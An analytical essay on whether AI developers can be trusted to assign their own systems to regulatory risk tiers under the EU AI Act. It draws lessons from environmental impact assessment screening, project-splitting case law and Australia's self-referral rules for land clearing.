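# Can AI developers be trusted to assign their own systems to risk tiers?

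## Risk tiers and who assigns them

A risk tier is a legal or policy category that determines how many duties apply to a system. Governments have long sorted medical devices, factories and building projects this way. They now do the same with artificial intelligence (AI), so that the maker of a spam filter does not face the same paperwork as a firm whose software ranks job applicants. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for chatbots and similar systems, and leaves most other software alone. Several AI companies have also written tiers for the dangerous abilities of their own models.

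Risk tiers exist because scrutiny is a burden for everyone involved. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as balancing harm against the burden of regulation. On their reading, lawmakers prohibit a system when its harm is excessive, impose requirements when these reduce the risk at a tolerable burden, and accept the risk when the burden of regulating would outweigh the benefit. Treating systems differently in this way requires someone to classify them.

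Risk varies more or less smoothly from one system to the next, but duties jump at the boundary between tiers. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe sorts 628 German AI startups by tier, cites 2021 studies for the European Commission that put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product of a 50-person company. A developer just above the high-risk line faces a bill of about that size, while one just below it pays little or nothing. It therefore matters a lot who decides which side of the line a system falls on.

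### Four ways to assign a tier

The lightest arrangement is self-assessment, in which the developer, owner or user of a system decides which tier it belongs to. Much of the AI Act works this way. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider judges whether a system has a high-risk use. National market surveillance authorities supervise that judgement. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

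An authority can also assign the tier itself before the product or project goes ahead, but it generally relies on a description written by the developer. A law can instead require an outside assessor, such as an accredited testing firm, to examine the system and vouch for its tier, though the developer often chooses and pays the firm. Or lawmakers can set a numerical threshold, measured in units such as hectares, tonnes or training compute (the total arithmetic that goes into training a model), above which heavier duties apply. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "significant risk", but the developer usually does the measuring.

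These arrangements differ less than they seem to. All of them rely largely on information from the developer, which bears the burden of a high tier. They differ in who else checks that information, and when.

Environmental regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Environmental impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects, which officials consider before deciding whether to permit it. *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the United States introduced it with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 and how governments around the world came to require it. A full assessment is slow and costly, so regulators begin with screening, an early decision on whether a project needs one. Screening and AI tiering are both quick judgements about whether to start an expensive process,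 based on limited information that comes mostly from the developer.

The parallel has limits. An inspector can visit a quarry, a surveyor can map it, and the neighbours will notice the lorries, but hardly anyone outside a bank sees its scoring model. Software also changes after release and gains new uses. The appliedAI Institute for Europe counted 2,451 uses across its 628 startups, nearly four each, and notes that the same document-analysis tool might be high-risk in human resources and low-risk in marketing. Projects on land change too, and Bond and colleagues observe that what developers build rarely follows the design in the assessment, but a dam doesn't quickly become a different kind of project. Software is easier to check in one respect, because an authority with access to the code and logs can rerun a system, which is impossible with a felled forest. Without that access, under-declaring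 risk is probably easier to get away with in AI than it ever was with quarries.

### Measuring reliability

Under-classification means placing a system in a lower tier than the rules require, by mistake or on purpose, and over-classification means placing it in a higher one. Under-classification deprives the public of a protection, while over-classification makes the developer pay for unnecessary work.

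In an illustrative set of 1,000 systems, 100 are truly high-risk. Owners correctly declare 70 of these as high-risk but declare the other 30 as low-risk. Owners of the 900 low-risk systems all declare them correctly.

| | Declared high | Declared low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Truly low-risk | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 declarations, 970 are correct, so self-assessment looks 97% accurate. But developers declared 30% of the truly high-risk systems to be low-risk, and those systems escaped the heavy tier that lawmakers wrote for them. This rate, the number of false low declarations divided by the number of truly high-risk systems, matters more than overall accuracy.

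Suppose the law sets up a public register that lists only declared high-risk systems. The register has 70 entries. An auditor who checks every one finds them all correct and can truthfully report that the register contains no mistakes. All 30 errors are among the 930 unlisted systems. To find them, the auditor would first need a list of those systems and would then have to check many of them. A random sample of 20 would miss all 30 errors about half the time, and a sample of 100 would contain about three.

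The length of the register doesn't show whether developers are classifying their systems honestly or evading the high-risk tier on a large scale either, because the true share of high-risk systems is unknown. Seventy in 1,000 is 7%, which is within the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission expected in 2021 to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe put 25.4% of the 559 startups it could classify in the high-risk tier, although it counted each startup by its riskiest use, which pushes the figure up. An earlier study of company systems, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), put the share between 18% and 58% under the drafts of the law, because it was unclear whether 40% of the sample was high-risk.

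Overall accuracy is also misleading because it combines two kinds of error, overrating risk and underrating it. To sort the German startups, the institute had five language models vote on each use, and two people then reviewed the answers. The models' tier matched the final one for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%. This agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own. In 57 of the 58 mismatches, the models had chosen the higher tier. A classifier with that record is a nuisance to industry but fairly safe for the public. If the errors ran the other way, the same 89.6% could include dozens of high-risk startups placed in too low a tier.

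### When under-declaring pays

A developer who thinks only about money compares the saving from the lower tier, *S*, with the penalty, *F*, multiplied by the probability *p* that an authority detects the false tier and punishes it. Under-declaring pays when

*S* > *p* × *F*

or, equivalently, when the chance of detection is below *S*/*F*.

Suppose a false declaration saves the developer €250,000, which is within the range of the compliance estimate above, and the fine is €5 million. The break-even chance of detection is then 5%. If the authority catches one false declaration in a hundred, the expected penalty is €50,000 and the developer comes out €200,000 ahead on average. Tripling the fine to €15 million raises the expected penalty to €150,000, which is still less than the saving. Keeping the fine at €5 million but catching one false declaration in ten raises the expected penalty to €500,000,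 which is more than the saving.

A bigger fine can make up for rare checks only if those checks catch some of the developers who declare too low a tier. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compares estimated compliance costs of up to €400,000 per system with the AI Act's top fine of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. The Act reserves that fine for prohibited practices, but even if a false tier also carried a €35 million fine, a developer who saved €400,000 by under-declaring would still gain if the authority caught fewer than about one in ninety. An authority that examines only the systems on its register catches almost none, so hardly any fine would be large enough to deter under-declaring.

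*F* is the fine a developer expects, which may be far below the statutory maximum. The maximum is hard to justify against a first offender with a plausible excuse, and such excuses are easy to find when specialists disagree about the tiers. If the expected fine is €500,000, the authority has to catch half of all offenders before a €250,000 saving is no longer worth the risk.

The inequality leaves some things out. Detection does not depend on inspectors alone, because former employees talk, customers ask for documents and journalists report on accidents. A developer who gets caught usually has to comply as well, which reduces the saving. Many firms also follow rules without making this calculation.

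Fear can also make developers overcautious. British developers tend to include topics in their environmental assessments that they could have left out. Bond and colleagues cite research that attributes this to fear of lawsuits, since a court case over an omission costs far more than another chapter. The AI equivalent would be placing a system in a higher tier than necessary out of prudence. The British developers are cautious because opponents of a project read the documents and sue, so *p* is high whatever the inspectors do.

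### Error, redesign and false description

A developer can put a system in the wrong tier without lying. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) tested 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, on a draft of the Act. The participants had no financial stake in their answers. Each classified four systems unaided and then four more with a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a tier. On the cases that the draft itself settled, they got 21 of 32 right (65.6%) without the chart and 23 of 32 (71.9%) with it, a gain of only two answers. Even with the chart, nearly half put software that reads patients' emotions in too light a tier.

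People who classify their own systems struggle as well. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of one large company classified AI systems from their work using a web tool that turned the final Act into questions. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question of whether another EU product law already required an outside check. In the 11 sessions that the researchers watched, several participants answered the questions on banned practices by considering possible misuse instead of the intended use, and often got the tier wrong, presumably by going too high. The study recorded difficulty and confidence, so it doesn't provide an error rate. There is also no record yet of how providers classify their systems when the high-risk duties are in force, because the EU has postponed those duties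 to December 2027 and August 2028.

Over-classification errors are useful evidence because honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions. If the owners of the 1,000 systems simply misread the law 10% of the time, they would over-classify 90 low-risk systems and under-classify 10 high-risk ones. Thirty under-classified systems and no over-classified ones suggest something other than simple misreading, though not necessarily fraud, since owners who are unsure may choose whichever tier costs them less.

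A developer who lawfully redesigns a system to reach a lower risk tier has not misclassified it. In an example from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, shift-planning software might be low-risk if it works from predicted customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it works from employees' characteristics. Removing the employee data to reach the lower tier serves the rule's purpose. If 10 of the 30 developers in the table's example had done the same, the table would show 90 high-risk systems and 20 misses.

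Describing a system falsely or evasively does not change its risk. The simple case is a lie on a form, but Yew and colleagues focus more on what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of their precedents is a 2001 Chrysler vehicle, which the company designed to count as a light truck in the United States, with lighter environmental requirements than a passenger car. Chrysler made a real design choice, so a change to the product does not prove good faith. One has to ask whether the change reduced the harm that the rule targets.

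Developers can manipulate risk estimates in the same way, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but it doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. Suppose that one chatbot conversation in 100,000 harms the user (again an illustrative figure). The risk per conversation is 0.001%, but over a million conversations a year, the developer should expect about ten harmful ones, and at least one is almost certain. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the per-conversation figure suggests a low tier. A developer can also collect very little data, observe no harm in it, and report a probability of zero.

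Four manoeuvres account for most of what a regulator has to worry about:

- Narrowing the stated purpose. The tier of an AI system often depends on its intended purpose, and the provider writes the documents that state it. A vendor can sell a "text-scoring tool" and never mention hiring. Under the European Commission's draft, a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.
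- Splitting. One project becomes several, each below the level at which duties start. A developer might file a wind farm as three clusters, or sell a hiring system as separate modules for reading, scoring and ranking applications.
- Sizing below the threshold. Against a limit of 50 hectares, a developer builds on 49. Enough such decisions produce bunching, an excess of cases just under the line.
- Not declaring. The developer files nothing, in the belief that the law does not apply or in the hope that nobody will ask. Yew and colleagues foresee firms adding a layer of human review so that they can argue that the product is no longer an AI system in the legal sense. This is the hardest to catch, since the authority has no file to open.

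Each of these can have an innocent explanation, and the paperwork can look the same either way. Some tools really are for marketing only, some modules really are separate products, and someone may have cut a 60-hectare site plan to 49 hectares to spare a wetland.

### The case for self-assessment

The best argument for letting developers classify their own systems is that they know the most about them. The appliedAI Institute for Europe used lawyers, engineers and five language models to classify startups from public descriptions, and still could not place 69 of the 628. One product predicted the behaviour of lithium-ion batteries. Its tier depended on whether it performed a safety function for a customer, which was not clear from the website. An official reading the same website would have had to ask the developer.

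Staffing is also a problem. If each use took one working day, which is probably optimistic, a single official would need about eleven years to work through the 2,451 uses of those startups, which come from only one country. Bond and colleagues describe environmental agencies that already lack the money to carry out their legal duties.

Approval in advance is also slow, and the paperwork tends to grow. Bond and colleagues quote figures showing that American impact statements average 700 pages, although the regulatory limit is 150, or 300 for unusually complex cases. Statements for British offshore wind farms had reached nearly 10,000 pages by 2013. A procedure on that scale suits a wind farm that will stand for decades better than software that its developer changes every week. In the 1,000-system example, it would delay 900 harmless products to catch 30 false declarations.

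Officials would also sometimes assign the wrong tier. In the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, participants with legal training classified 71.4% of the settled cases correctly without help (ten of fourteen). That is a tiny sample, and regulators would improve with practice, but even specialists would still make some honest mistakes.

These are good reasons for the developer to decide first, but much weaker reasons for nobody to review that decision. Checking a sample of declarations takes far less staff than approving all of them and delays no one's launch. Developers may also know their system well without knowing the law. After the observed sessions, only half of the participants whom Schnitzer and colleagues surveyed felt confident about classifying with the tool on their own. Knowing far more than the authority does help a developer classify a system correctly, but it helps just as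 much if the developer wants to leave out a detail that would have raised the tier.

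## European environmental assessment and the splitting of projects

Under European Union environmental law, a public authority screens each project to make the first decision about its tier and publishes its reasons, whereas Australian law leaves developers to decide whether to refer a project for approval. But the European authority works from the developer's description, and the developer chooses how much of a scheme to put into one application. Much of the case law on screening is about that choice.

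### How the Directive screens projects

The EU adopted its Environmental Impact Assessment Directive in 1985. It generally requires an assessment before consent for projects likely to have significant effects on the environment because of factors such as their nature, size or location. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the text as amended that year, divides projects into two lists. Projects in Annex I, such as motorways, always need a full assessment. For projects in Annex II, which include urban development and smaller roads, each member state chooses whether to screen case by case, by thresholds or other criteria, or by a combination of the two.

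In a case-by-case examination, the developer first submits information on the project's characteristics and its likely significant effects. The authority then weighs this against the criteria in Annex III, which cover the project, its location and its potential impact. It must normally decide within 90 days of receiving everything required from the developer. It must publish its main reasons whether or not it asks for a full assessment.

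The developer may also describe features of the project that would avoid significant harm. If the authority then decides against a full assessment, it must state those features in its published decision. A quarry operator can therefore lawfully avoid a full assessment by promising to stay away from a stream, but the promise is public, and neighbours can check whether the operator keeps it.

A state can also set a lower threshold, below which a project needs neither an assessment nor an examination, and an upper one, above which it always needs an assessment. Most of the problems have involved these thresholds.

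### Irish bogs

In the 1990s Ireland set its thresholds by area alone. Peat extraction needed an assessment from 50 hectares, new forest above 70 (200 until 1996), and land reclamation from 100. No authority had to consider what stood on smaller sites. The European Commission sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided the case in 1999 (*Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*).

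One of the Commission's examples was Clonfinane, a 187-hectare bog in County Tipperary that Ireland had planned to include in a network of nature reserves. A peat extraction project began there in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time somebody raised the question in 1996, the works covered more than 50 hectares. That year the Commission approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the euro's predecessor) to preserve Clonfinane and the neighbouring bog. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project in the country had ever had an impact assessment, although machinery had turned small-scale cutting into an industry.

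Small projects can also do as much damage together as one large project, even when nobody has split anything. A 1996 survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare full of rare plants and archaeological remains, found 59 new reclamation sites where people had bulldozed the rock and sown grass. The sites covered 256 hectares in total, an average of just over four hectares each, while the threshold was 100 hectares. Ireland replied that this was a small part of an area of about 30,000 hectares, but the court found that the clearances, taken together, were likely to have significant effects. The court did not suggest that a single developer was behind them.

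Ireland did have a rule against splitting forestry projects. Applicants had to count any adjacent land that they, or someone acting for them, had planted in the previous three years. But they did not have to count land planted by anyone else, so three neighbours could each plant 65 hectares and turn 195 hectares of bog into forest with no assessment. One company planting the same land within three years would have needed an assessment.

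Ireland's main defence was that the Commission had not shown that anyone had misused the thresholds. The CJEU held that the Commission didn't have to, because the defect lay in the wording of the Irish rules. A directive meant to prevent damage would make little sense if the Commission had to wait for damage before acting. A state exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds by size alone, ignoring a project's nature and location, or if it fails to guard against splitting. To fix the first fault, the court suggested several thresholds that vary with the type of project or the place.

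The ruling is therefore strong authority on what thresholds must do, but it is only weak evidence of how developers behave. The Commission itself complained that concrete evidence about projects below a threshold is hard to find. These projects are like the unlisted systems in the 1,000-system example.

### The Madrid ring road

In the second case the splitting was obvious. Madrid's city council wanted to rebuild almost all of the M-30, the city's ring road, and put long stretches underground. Regional rules required an assessment for road works on a section longer than five kilometres. The council divided the scheme into 15 sub-projects, only one of which exceeded that length, although the whole scheme was far longer. By some estimates, the scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. An environmental group took the council to court, and a Madrid judge asked the CJEU for guidance.

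In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the council said it had never meant to avoid the Directive. It argued that the annexes mention motorways, express roads and roads, but not *urban* roads, and that the works would benefit the environment anyway. The CJEU rejected both arguments, holding that "roads" includes urban roads and that expected benefits have no bearing on whether a project needs an assessment. It also held that the council could not defeat the Directive's purpose by splitting a project. The court left it to the Madrid judge to decide whether the sub-projects had to be assessed together, in particular because of their geographical proximity, similarities and interactions.

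The council here was both the developer and the public authority that approved the works. Taking the tier decision away from the developer achieves little if the developer and the authority are the same body. The council approved the projects in January 2005, but the court did not rule until July 2008, when the road was almost complete, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*.

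### Four permits off Puglia

Global Petroleum, an Australian company, applied in August 2013 for four permits to explore for oil and gas off the coast of Puglia in southern Italy. The four areas adjoined one another, and each was slightly under 750 square kilometres, the most that Italian law allowed for a single permit. This looks like blatant project splitting, and the regional government argued that it was.

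The 750-square-kilometre limit, however, capped the size of a permit and did not determine whether a project needed an environmental assessment. Global Petroleum asked for an assessment of all four survey projects, which would use blasts of compressed air that can harm marine life, and the ministries declared all four compatible with the environment. So the company had not escaped the heavier tier. In *Regione Puglia* (2022), the CJEU held that EU law lets a state grant one operator several adjoining permits, provided that the combined area still suits efficient exploration and open competition. The authorities must also assess the projects' cumulative effect. Stangl, in *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, found the outcome unsurprising because the EU's rules on oil and gas permits leave member states a lot of discretion.

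The Puglia case shows that numbers just under a limit are not enough to establish evasion. The applicant sought four areas of almost 750 square kilometres each, which is good evidence that it knew the limit, but whether it avoided a protection depends on what the limit was for. Assessors looking at each area separately might still find the noise in the sea tolerable every time and never consider the total, so the court insisted on cumulative assessment.

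### When several applications are one project

British courts have worked with the same Directive in more detail, and their test goes back to a 1991 judgment. An authority should treat applications together if each is in reality an integral part of "an inevitably more substantial development". Lawrence, in *When two become one*, sets out the four factors that the High Court listed in a 2019 case, *Wingfield*:

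- whether the same person owns or promotes both sites;
- whether the same committee decides both applications on the same day, using reports that refer to each other;
- whether one part can function without the other;
- whether each development is justified on its own merits and goes ahead independently.

*Wingfield* concerned a plan for up to 370 homes in Canterbury, next to a site that had received outline permission a year earlier. The court found that the two developments were separate projects, and that nothing in front of the council should have prompted it to ask whether they were one. A council that hears nothing about a connection may therefore have no duty to look for one.

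In the 2013 *Burridge* case, a biomass plant was to make gas and pipe it underground to a heat and power plant about a kilometre away. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* reports that the Court of Appeal held the two plants to be one project. In *Larkfleet*, the same court held that a relief road and nearby housing were separate projects. Hawkins explains in *When two developments constitute a single project* that two schemes do not become one merely because they have cumulative effects. The authority can assess the cumulative effects of each, and the full assessment of the *Larkfleet* road had taken account of the housing.

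Claims of project splitting rarely succeed in Britain, according to the law firm Brodies. Its example of one that did concerns a "bridge to nowhere", built over a railway to open up land for future housing, with no connecting road on either side. The planning authority and the High Court considered the bridge a separate project, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. By contrast, the courts did not treat a sewage pumping station in Llandaff as part of a large housing development, because the station would serve other developments too. The assessment of the Sizewell C nuclear power station also did not have to include its permanent water supply.

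Some factors are easier to get around than others. A developer can set up a second company or file the second application six months later, and Lawrence advises developers to consider the risk of an assessment before they buy several nearby sites or apply for them at around the same time. Functional dependence is much harder to disguise, because a developer would have to explain why it was building a gas-burning plant with no gas supply or a bridge with no road. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act address a similar question about systems that a provider splits into parts. Functional dependence is probably the most promising factor to apply there, since the parts of a hiring system have to exchange data to be useful.

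This leaves a lot to the authority's judgment, which a British court will overturn only if it is irrational or contains some other legal error. Two councils could therefore reach opposite answers on similar facts, and both decisions could survive a challenge.

### How common splitting is

Splitting is well documented in case law, but its overall rate is poorly measured. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, examined the literature, legislation, case law and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. This is an informed judgement based on many cases rather than a measured rate. Court files contain only the splits that somebody noticed and could afford to challenge, and they don't show how many ordinary projects there are for each disputed one.

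The study establishes that developers split projects in several ways and for various reasons. Most prevention efforts have tried to stop developers from dividing a project into parts so small that none needs an assessment. But a developer can also leave parts of a project out of an assessment that does take place. The project is then in the right tier on paper, but the authority never sees the whole of it. A count of projects that avoided assessment would not include these cases.

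Enríquez de Salamanca proposes remedies at different stages. Countries could strengthen strategic assessment, which covers plans and programmes before individual projects exist, and explicitly forbid splitting. They could also give the authority that approves the project a larger role and replace thresholds with case-by-case examination. For projects that need an assessment, requiring an early decision on what it must cover would make it harder to drop a part later. A follow-up paper, *SEA and EIA* (Enríquez-de-Salamanca, 2023), recommended a common screening stage for plans and projects to decide whether a proposal needs an assessment and, if so, which kind.

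In *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022) drew on EU and Greek judgments and the habits of Greek administrators to propose criteria that could serve as rebuttable presumptions. If an application met the criteria, the authority would presume a split unless someone showed otherwise. Shifting the burden of proof in this way is attractive because the developer knows why there are two applications and can usually explain an innocent reason easily, while an official may need months to prove that the project was split to avoid assessment. The work is legal analysis and gives no figures on how often the presumption would be right.

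*Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023) is a dissertation that aimed to describe project splitting in Malta, which researchers had not documented there. It draws on interviews with ten people: officials, assessment practitioners, developers and their legal advisers, and environmental campaigners. The largest theme in the analysis was what interviewees thought made splitting possible, including developers' resistance to assessment, weak public participation, political influence and gaps in local plans. Interviewees also discussed how to tell splitting from legitimate phasing, and they saw both benefits and dangers in informal talks between developers and the authority. Ten interviews can reveal mechanisms that a court file would not, but they can't support an estimate of how common splitting is in Malta.

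The best numbers come from *Land take and the effectiveness of project screening in Environmental Impact Assessment*, a study by Geneletti, Biasiolli and Morrison-Saunders that was not designed to measure splitting. It covers 217 quarries, roads, ski areas and small urban developments in Trentino, a mountainous region of northern Italy, over the 15 years from 2001. Under Trentino's thresholds, 89 of them went straight to a full assessment. The authority had 45 days to examine each of the other 128, using a short report based largely on existing data. It sent 18 on to a full assessment and let 110 proceed without one.

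The researchers laid the outline of each project over a land-cover map from 2000 and measured how much farmland and natural land it took. Together the projects took 2,086 hectares, and the 110 without a full assessment accounted for 40.8% of that.

The 40% figure shows how much harm can accumulate in the lower tier when every decision considers one project at a time. It does not show that developers split projects or that the authority misclassified them. The lower-tier projects made up about half the sample and took less land each, roughly as expected if screening works. The figure also excludes projects too small to enter the system, so the share of land lost without a full assessment was presumably higher.

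To measure how often projects are split, researchers would need a list of all projects, including exempt ones, with their owners, dates and locations. They would then have to judge which neighbouring projects were really one. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed on this question about one bridge, so any estimate would have a wide margin of error.

### Thresholds or case-by-case examination

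Thresholds are quick and consistent, and a developer can predict the outcome before buying land. Geneletti and colleagues list the same advantages, along with the drawback that a threshold treats similar projects alike, however sensitive their surroundings. The predictability also makes it possible for developers to split projects.

Case-by-case examination removes the threshold that developers can try to stay below, but it introduces inconsistency. Among ski areas in Trentino, the projects that officials selected for a full assessment took on average 6.1 times as much land as those they let through. For small urban developments the ratio was 3.9. For quarries the pattern was reversed, and the projects let through took 3.5 times as much land as those selected.

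| Project type | Examined case by case | Sent to full assessment | Average land taken, selected projects compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski areas | 37 | 7 | 6.1 times as much |
| Small urban developments | 37 | 6 | 3.9 times as much |
| Quarries | 40 | 4 | less than a third as much |

The quarry result rests on only four selected projects, and officials may have chosen them for good reasons that a land map doesn't capture, such as noise or groundwater. The result is still uncomfortable, because the same officials applied the same procedure and did well on ski runs but apparently badly on quarries. Geneletti and colleagues recommend that the preliminary reports state the land take explicitly, which would at least show decision-makers the figure.

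Giving officials discretion does not stop splitting either, because an official who examines applications case by case still sees only the application. The British disputes arose even though planning authorities had to consider other existing or approved development when they screened.

Most countries therefore mix the two methods. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025), commissioned by Ireland's planning regulator, compares Ireland with England, Wallonia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria. The Netherlands relies mainly on case-by-case examination. Wallonia, France, Germany and Austria use what the report calls a traffic-light approach, in which some projects always need an assessment, some never do, and officials examine those in between. England, Germany and Austria set lower thresholds near sensitive sites, which addresses the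 CJEU's objection to rules based only on size but does little about splitting. England and France, unlike Germany, also have the power to call in a project that falls below the thresholds but may still do serious harm.

Ireland no longer exempts projects below a threshold from all scrutiny. A scheme of more than 500 homes needs a full assessment, but a planning authority must at least briefly examine the nature, size or location of a smaller one. If it has a realistic doubt about significant effects, it asks the developer for more information. A developer who applies for 490 homes therefore avoids the automatic full assessment but still faces scrutiny. Officials spend time on many harmless projects as a result. According to the review, this can be expected of any system that examines every project, while hard cut-offs can be expected to let some harmful projects through unexamined. The review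 describes a safety net as prudent wherever a state exempts projects below a threshold, but it deliberately recommends none of the four approaches it analyses in depth.

The evidence favours Ireland's present arrangement over the one it had in the 1990s, at least where officials have time to carry it out. A threshold that triggers automatic duties does little harm if someone also checks the projects below it. If smaller projects are exempt from any check, developers have a reason to split theirs, and the authority lacks the records that would reveal the split. A safety net falls between these two arrangements, because it works only if an official or a neighbour notices the project and reports it.

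EU lawmakers are considering changes that could make it more attractive to build in stages. Under a proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments*, an extension of an existing project would get only a screening, unless it involved major works with risks at least as great as those of the original. Suppose a developer builds a plant and then enlarges it three times, by half its original size each time. The finished plant is two and a half times its original size, yet each extension might pose less risk than the original plant and escape a full assessment, unless the authority assesses the extensions together. Votemap's *Pospešitev postopka presoje vplivov na okolje*, a record of the vote in Slovenian, reports that Parliament adopted its position on the proposal on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, and still has to negotiate the final text with the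 member states.

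## Australia's rule that developers decide whether to seek approval

Unlike EU law, Australia's main national environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), lets whoever plans a project, from a farmer clearing a paddock to a company digging a mine, make the first decision about its tier. If they judge that the project is likely to have a significant impact on something the Act protects, such as a threatened species or the Great Barrier Reef, they must refer it to the environment minister. Otherwise they can start work without telling the federal government. This is the closest environmental parallel to an AI developer classifying its own system, because a low rating means the regulator doesn't review the case at all.

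The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audited the system in 2020, says the developer has to determine whether the action is likely to affect a protected matter, whether the effect would be significant, and whether an exemption applies. The second question is the hardest. The National Environmental Protection Agency (National EPA), which became the regulator in July 2026, explains the test in *Agriculture and the EPBC Act* (2026), its guide for farmers. A significant impact is one that is "important, notable, or of consequence" in its context, with no set number of hectares. "Likely" means a real or not remote chance, which can be well below 50%, so a farmer who sees a one-in-five chance of serious damage to koala habitat should probably refer the clearing, even though most people would call that damage unlikely.

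Once a developer refers an action, the minister or a delegate has 20 business days to respond, including ten for public comment. They can decide that the action needs no approval, that it needs none if the developer carries it out in a particular manner, or that it is a "controlled action", which needs a formal assessment and approval. With the second decision, they recognise a developer's lawful redesign and record its promise to follow it.

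A referral costs A$6,577. Beef Central's *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today* (2026) reports that small family farms also have to pay, but according to the National EPA, individuals not acting for a company and small businesses with a turnover below A$10 million are exempt. Delay is probably the bigger deterrent. The process for a controlled action takes from three months to a couple of years, and the landholder must not start work until it ends. ANAO found that the environment department, then the regulator, met the legal deadline for only 20 of 368 key decisions in 2018–19, and that approval decisions were 116 days late on average. Slow decisions make it more tempting not to refer, since a landholder who doesn't refer can start clearing immediately.

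### Clearing without a referral

The department's files cover only the actions that somebody chose to refer, just as the register in the 1,000-system example lists only declared high-risk systems. Land clearing can be checked another way, because satellites record tree loss whether or not the owner referred the clearing.

*Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward et al., 2019) combined satellite data on forest and woodland with maps of potential habitat for 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. More than 7.7 million hectares of this potential habitat were cleared between 2000 and 2017, and over 93% of that clearing was never referred to the federal government. The koala lost about a million hectares, or 2.3% of its potential habitat, while the Mount Cooper striped skink, a lizard, lost a quarter.

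Ward and colleagues' 93% is the share of all clearing in potential habitat that was not referred. The rate at which developers wrongly declare a low tier would count only clearing that needed a referral, and it could be very different. A species map covers places where an animal might live, and it may not live in a given paddock. The duty to refer applies only to significant impacts, so a farmer who removes a few trees from poor habitat does not need to refer the clearing. The Act also exempts some land uses that began before it took effect in July 2000. A limitation in the other direction is that a map of forest and woodland misses the clearing of native grassland, which can also be protected.

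The table shows how much the miss rate depends on the share of unreferred clearing that was lawful, which nobody has measured. It divides the 7.7 million hectares into 7.16 million unreferred and 0.54 million referred, and the calculation assumes that all the referred clearing needed a referral. If some of it didn't, the miss rates would be higher.

| Assumed share of unreferred clearing that was lawful | Unreferred clearing that broke the rule | Miss rate by area |
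|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 million hectares | 87% |
| 90% | 0.7 million hectares | 57% |
| 99% | 0.07 million hectares | 12% |

Even if 90% of the unreferred clearing was lawful, landholders would have failed to refer more than half of the area they should have referred. That share would fall to about one in eight if 99% of the unreferred clearing was lawful, which is possible but a lot to assume about several million hectares.

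Several of the researchers came from organisations that campaign against land clearing, including the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF), the Australian Conservation Foundation and the Wilderness Society (University of Queensland, 2019). A map in the university's announcement labels all the unreferred loss "non-compliant", and Martin Taylor of WWF-Australia, one of the senior authors, said it was hard to see how the clearing could be anything other than unlawful. Both claims go further than the data allow. The campaigners' involvement is less reason to doubt the number of hectares, because the team used the government's forest and woodland maps and anyone can repeat the comparison. WWF-Australia's *Pervasive inaction on national conservation law in Queensland* (2020) addressed one weakness of the study by counting only known or likely habitat, and still listed areas that landholders had cleared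 without a referral in 2016–18.

In *Environment laws have failed to tackle the extinction emergency*, a summary of their work for a general audience in The Conversation, the researchers wrote that it was unclear why so few people refer their clearing. Landholders may have assessed their clearing and concluded that the impact would not be significant. They may also have wanted to avoid the expense, not known about the law, or not cared. Satellite images of the cleared land can't distinguish between these explanations.

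The same article reports that only 1.3% of referrals for habitat loss came from agriculture, although clearing for pasture is the main cause of that loss. This figure may be more informative than the 93%. Almost all the other referrals came from urban developers, mining companies and commercial developers. The exemption for older land uses probably explains part of the gap, since farms are more likely than housing estates to be continuing a use that began before 2000. Ignorance of the law may also explain some of it, as WWF-Australia (2025) described a "widespread misconception" that national law does not cover clearing for agriculture. A big developer also has lenders, lawyers and neighbours who may ask whether it has federal approval, while a grazier on a remote property may have none. The same rule could easily produce careful self-assessment in one industry and hardly any in another.

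### What the 2020 audit found

In the 19 years to the end of June 2019, developers referred 6,253 actions. The minister or a delegate decided that 1,846 needed approval and 4,038 did not, and rejected ten as clearly unacceptable. The rest had no referral decision, in some cases because the developer had withdrawn. So more than two-thirds of the decided referrals were for actions that needed no approval.

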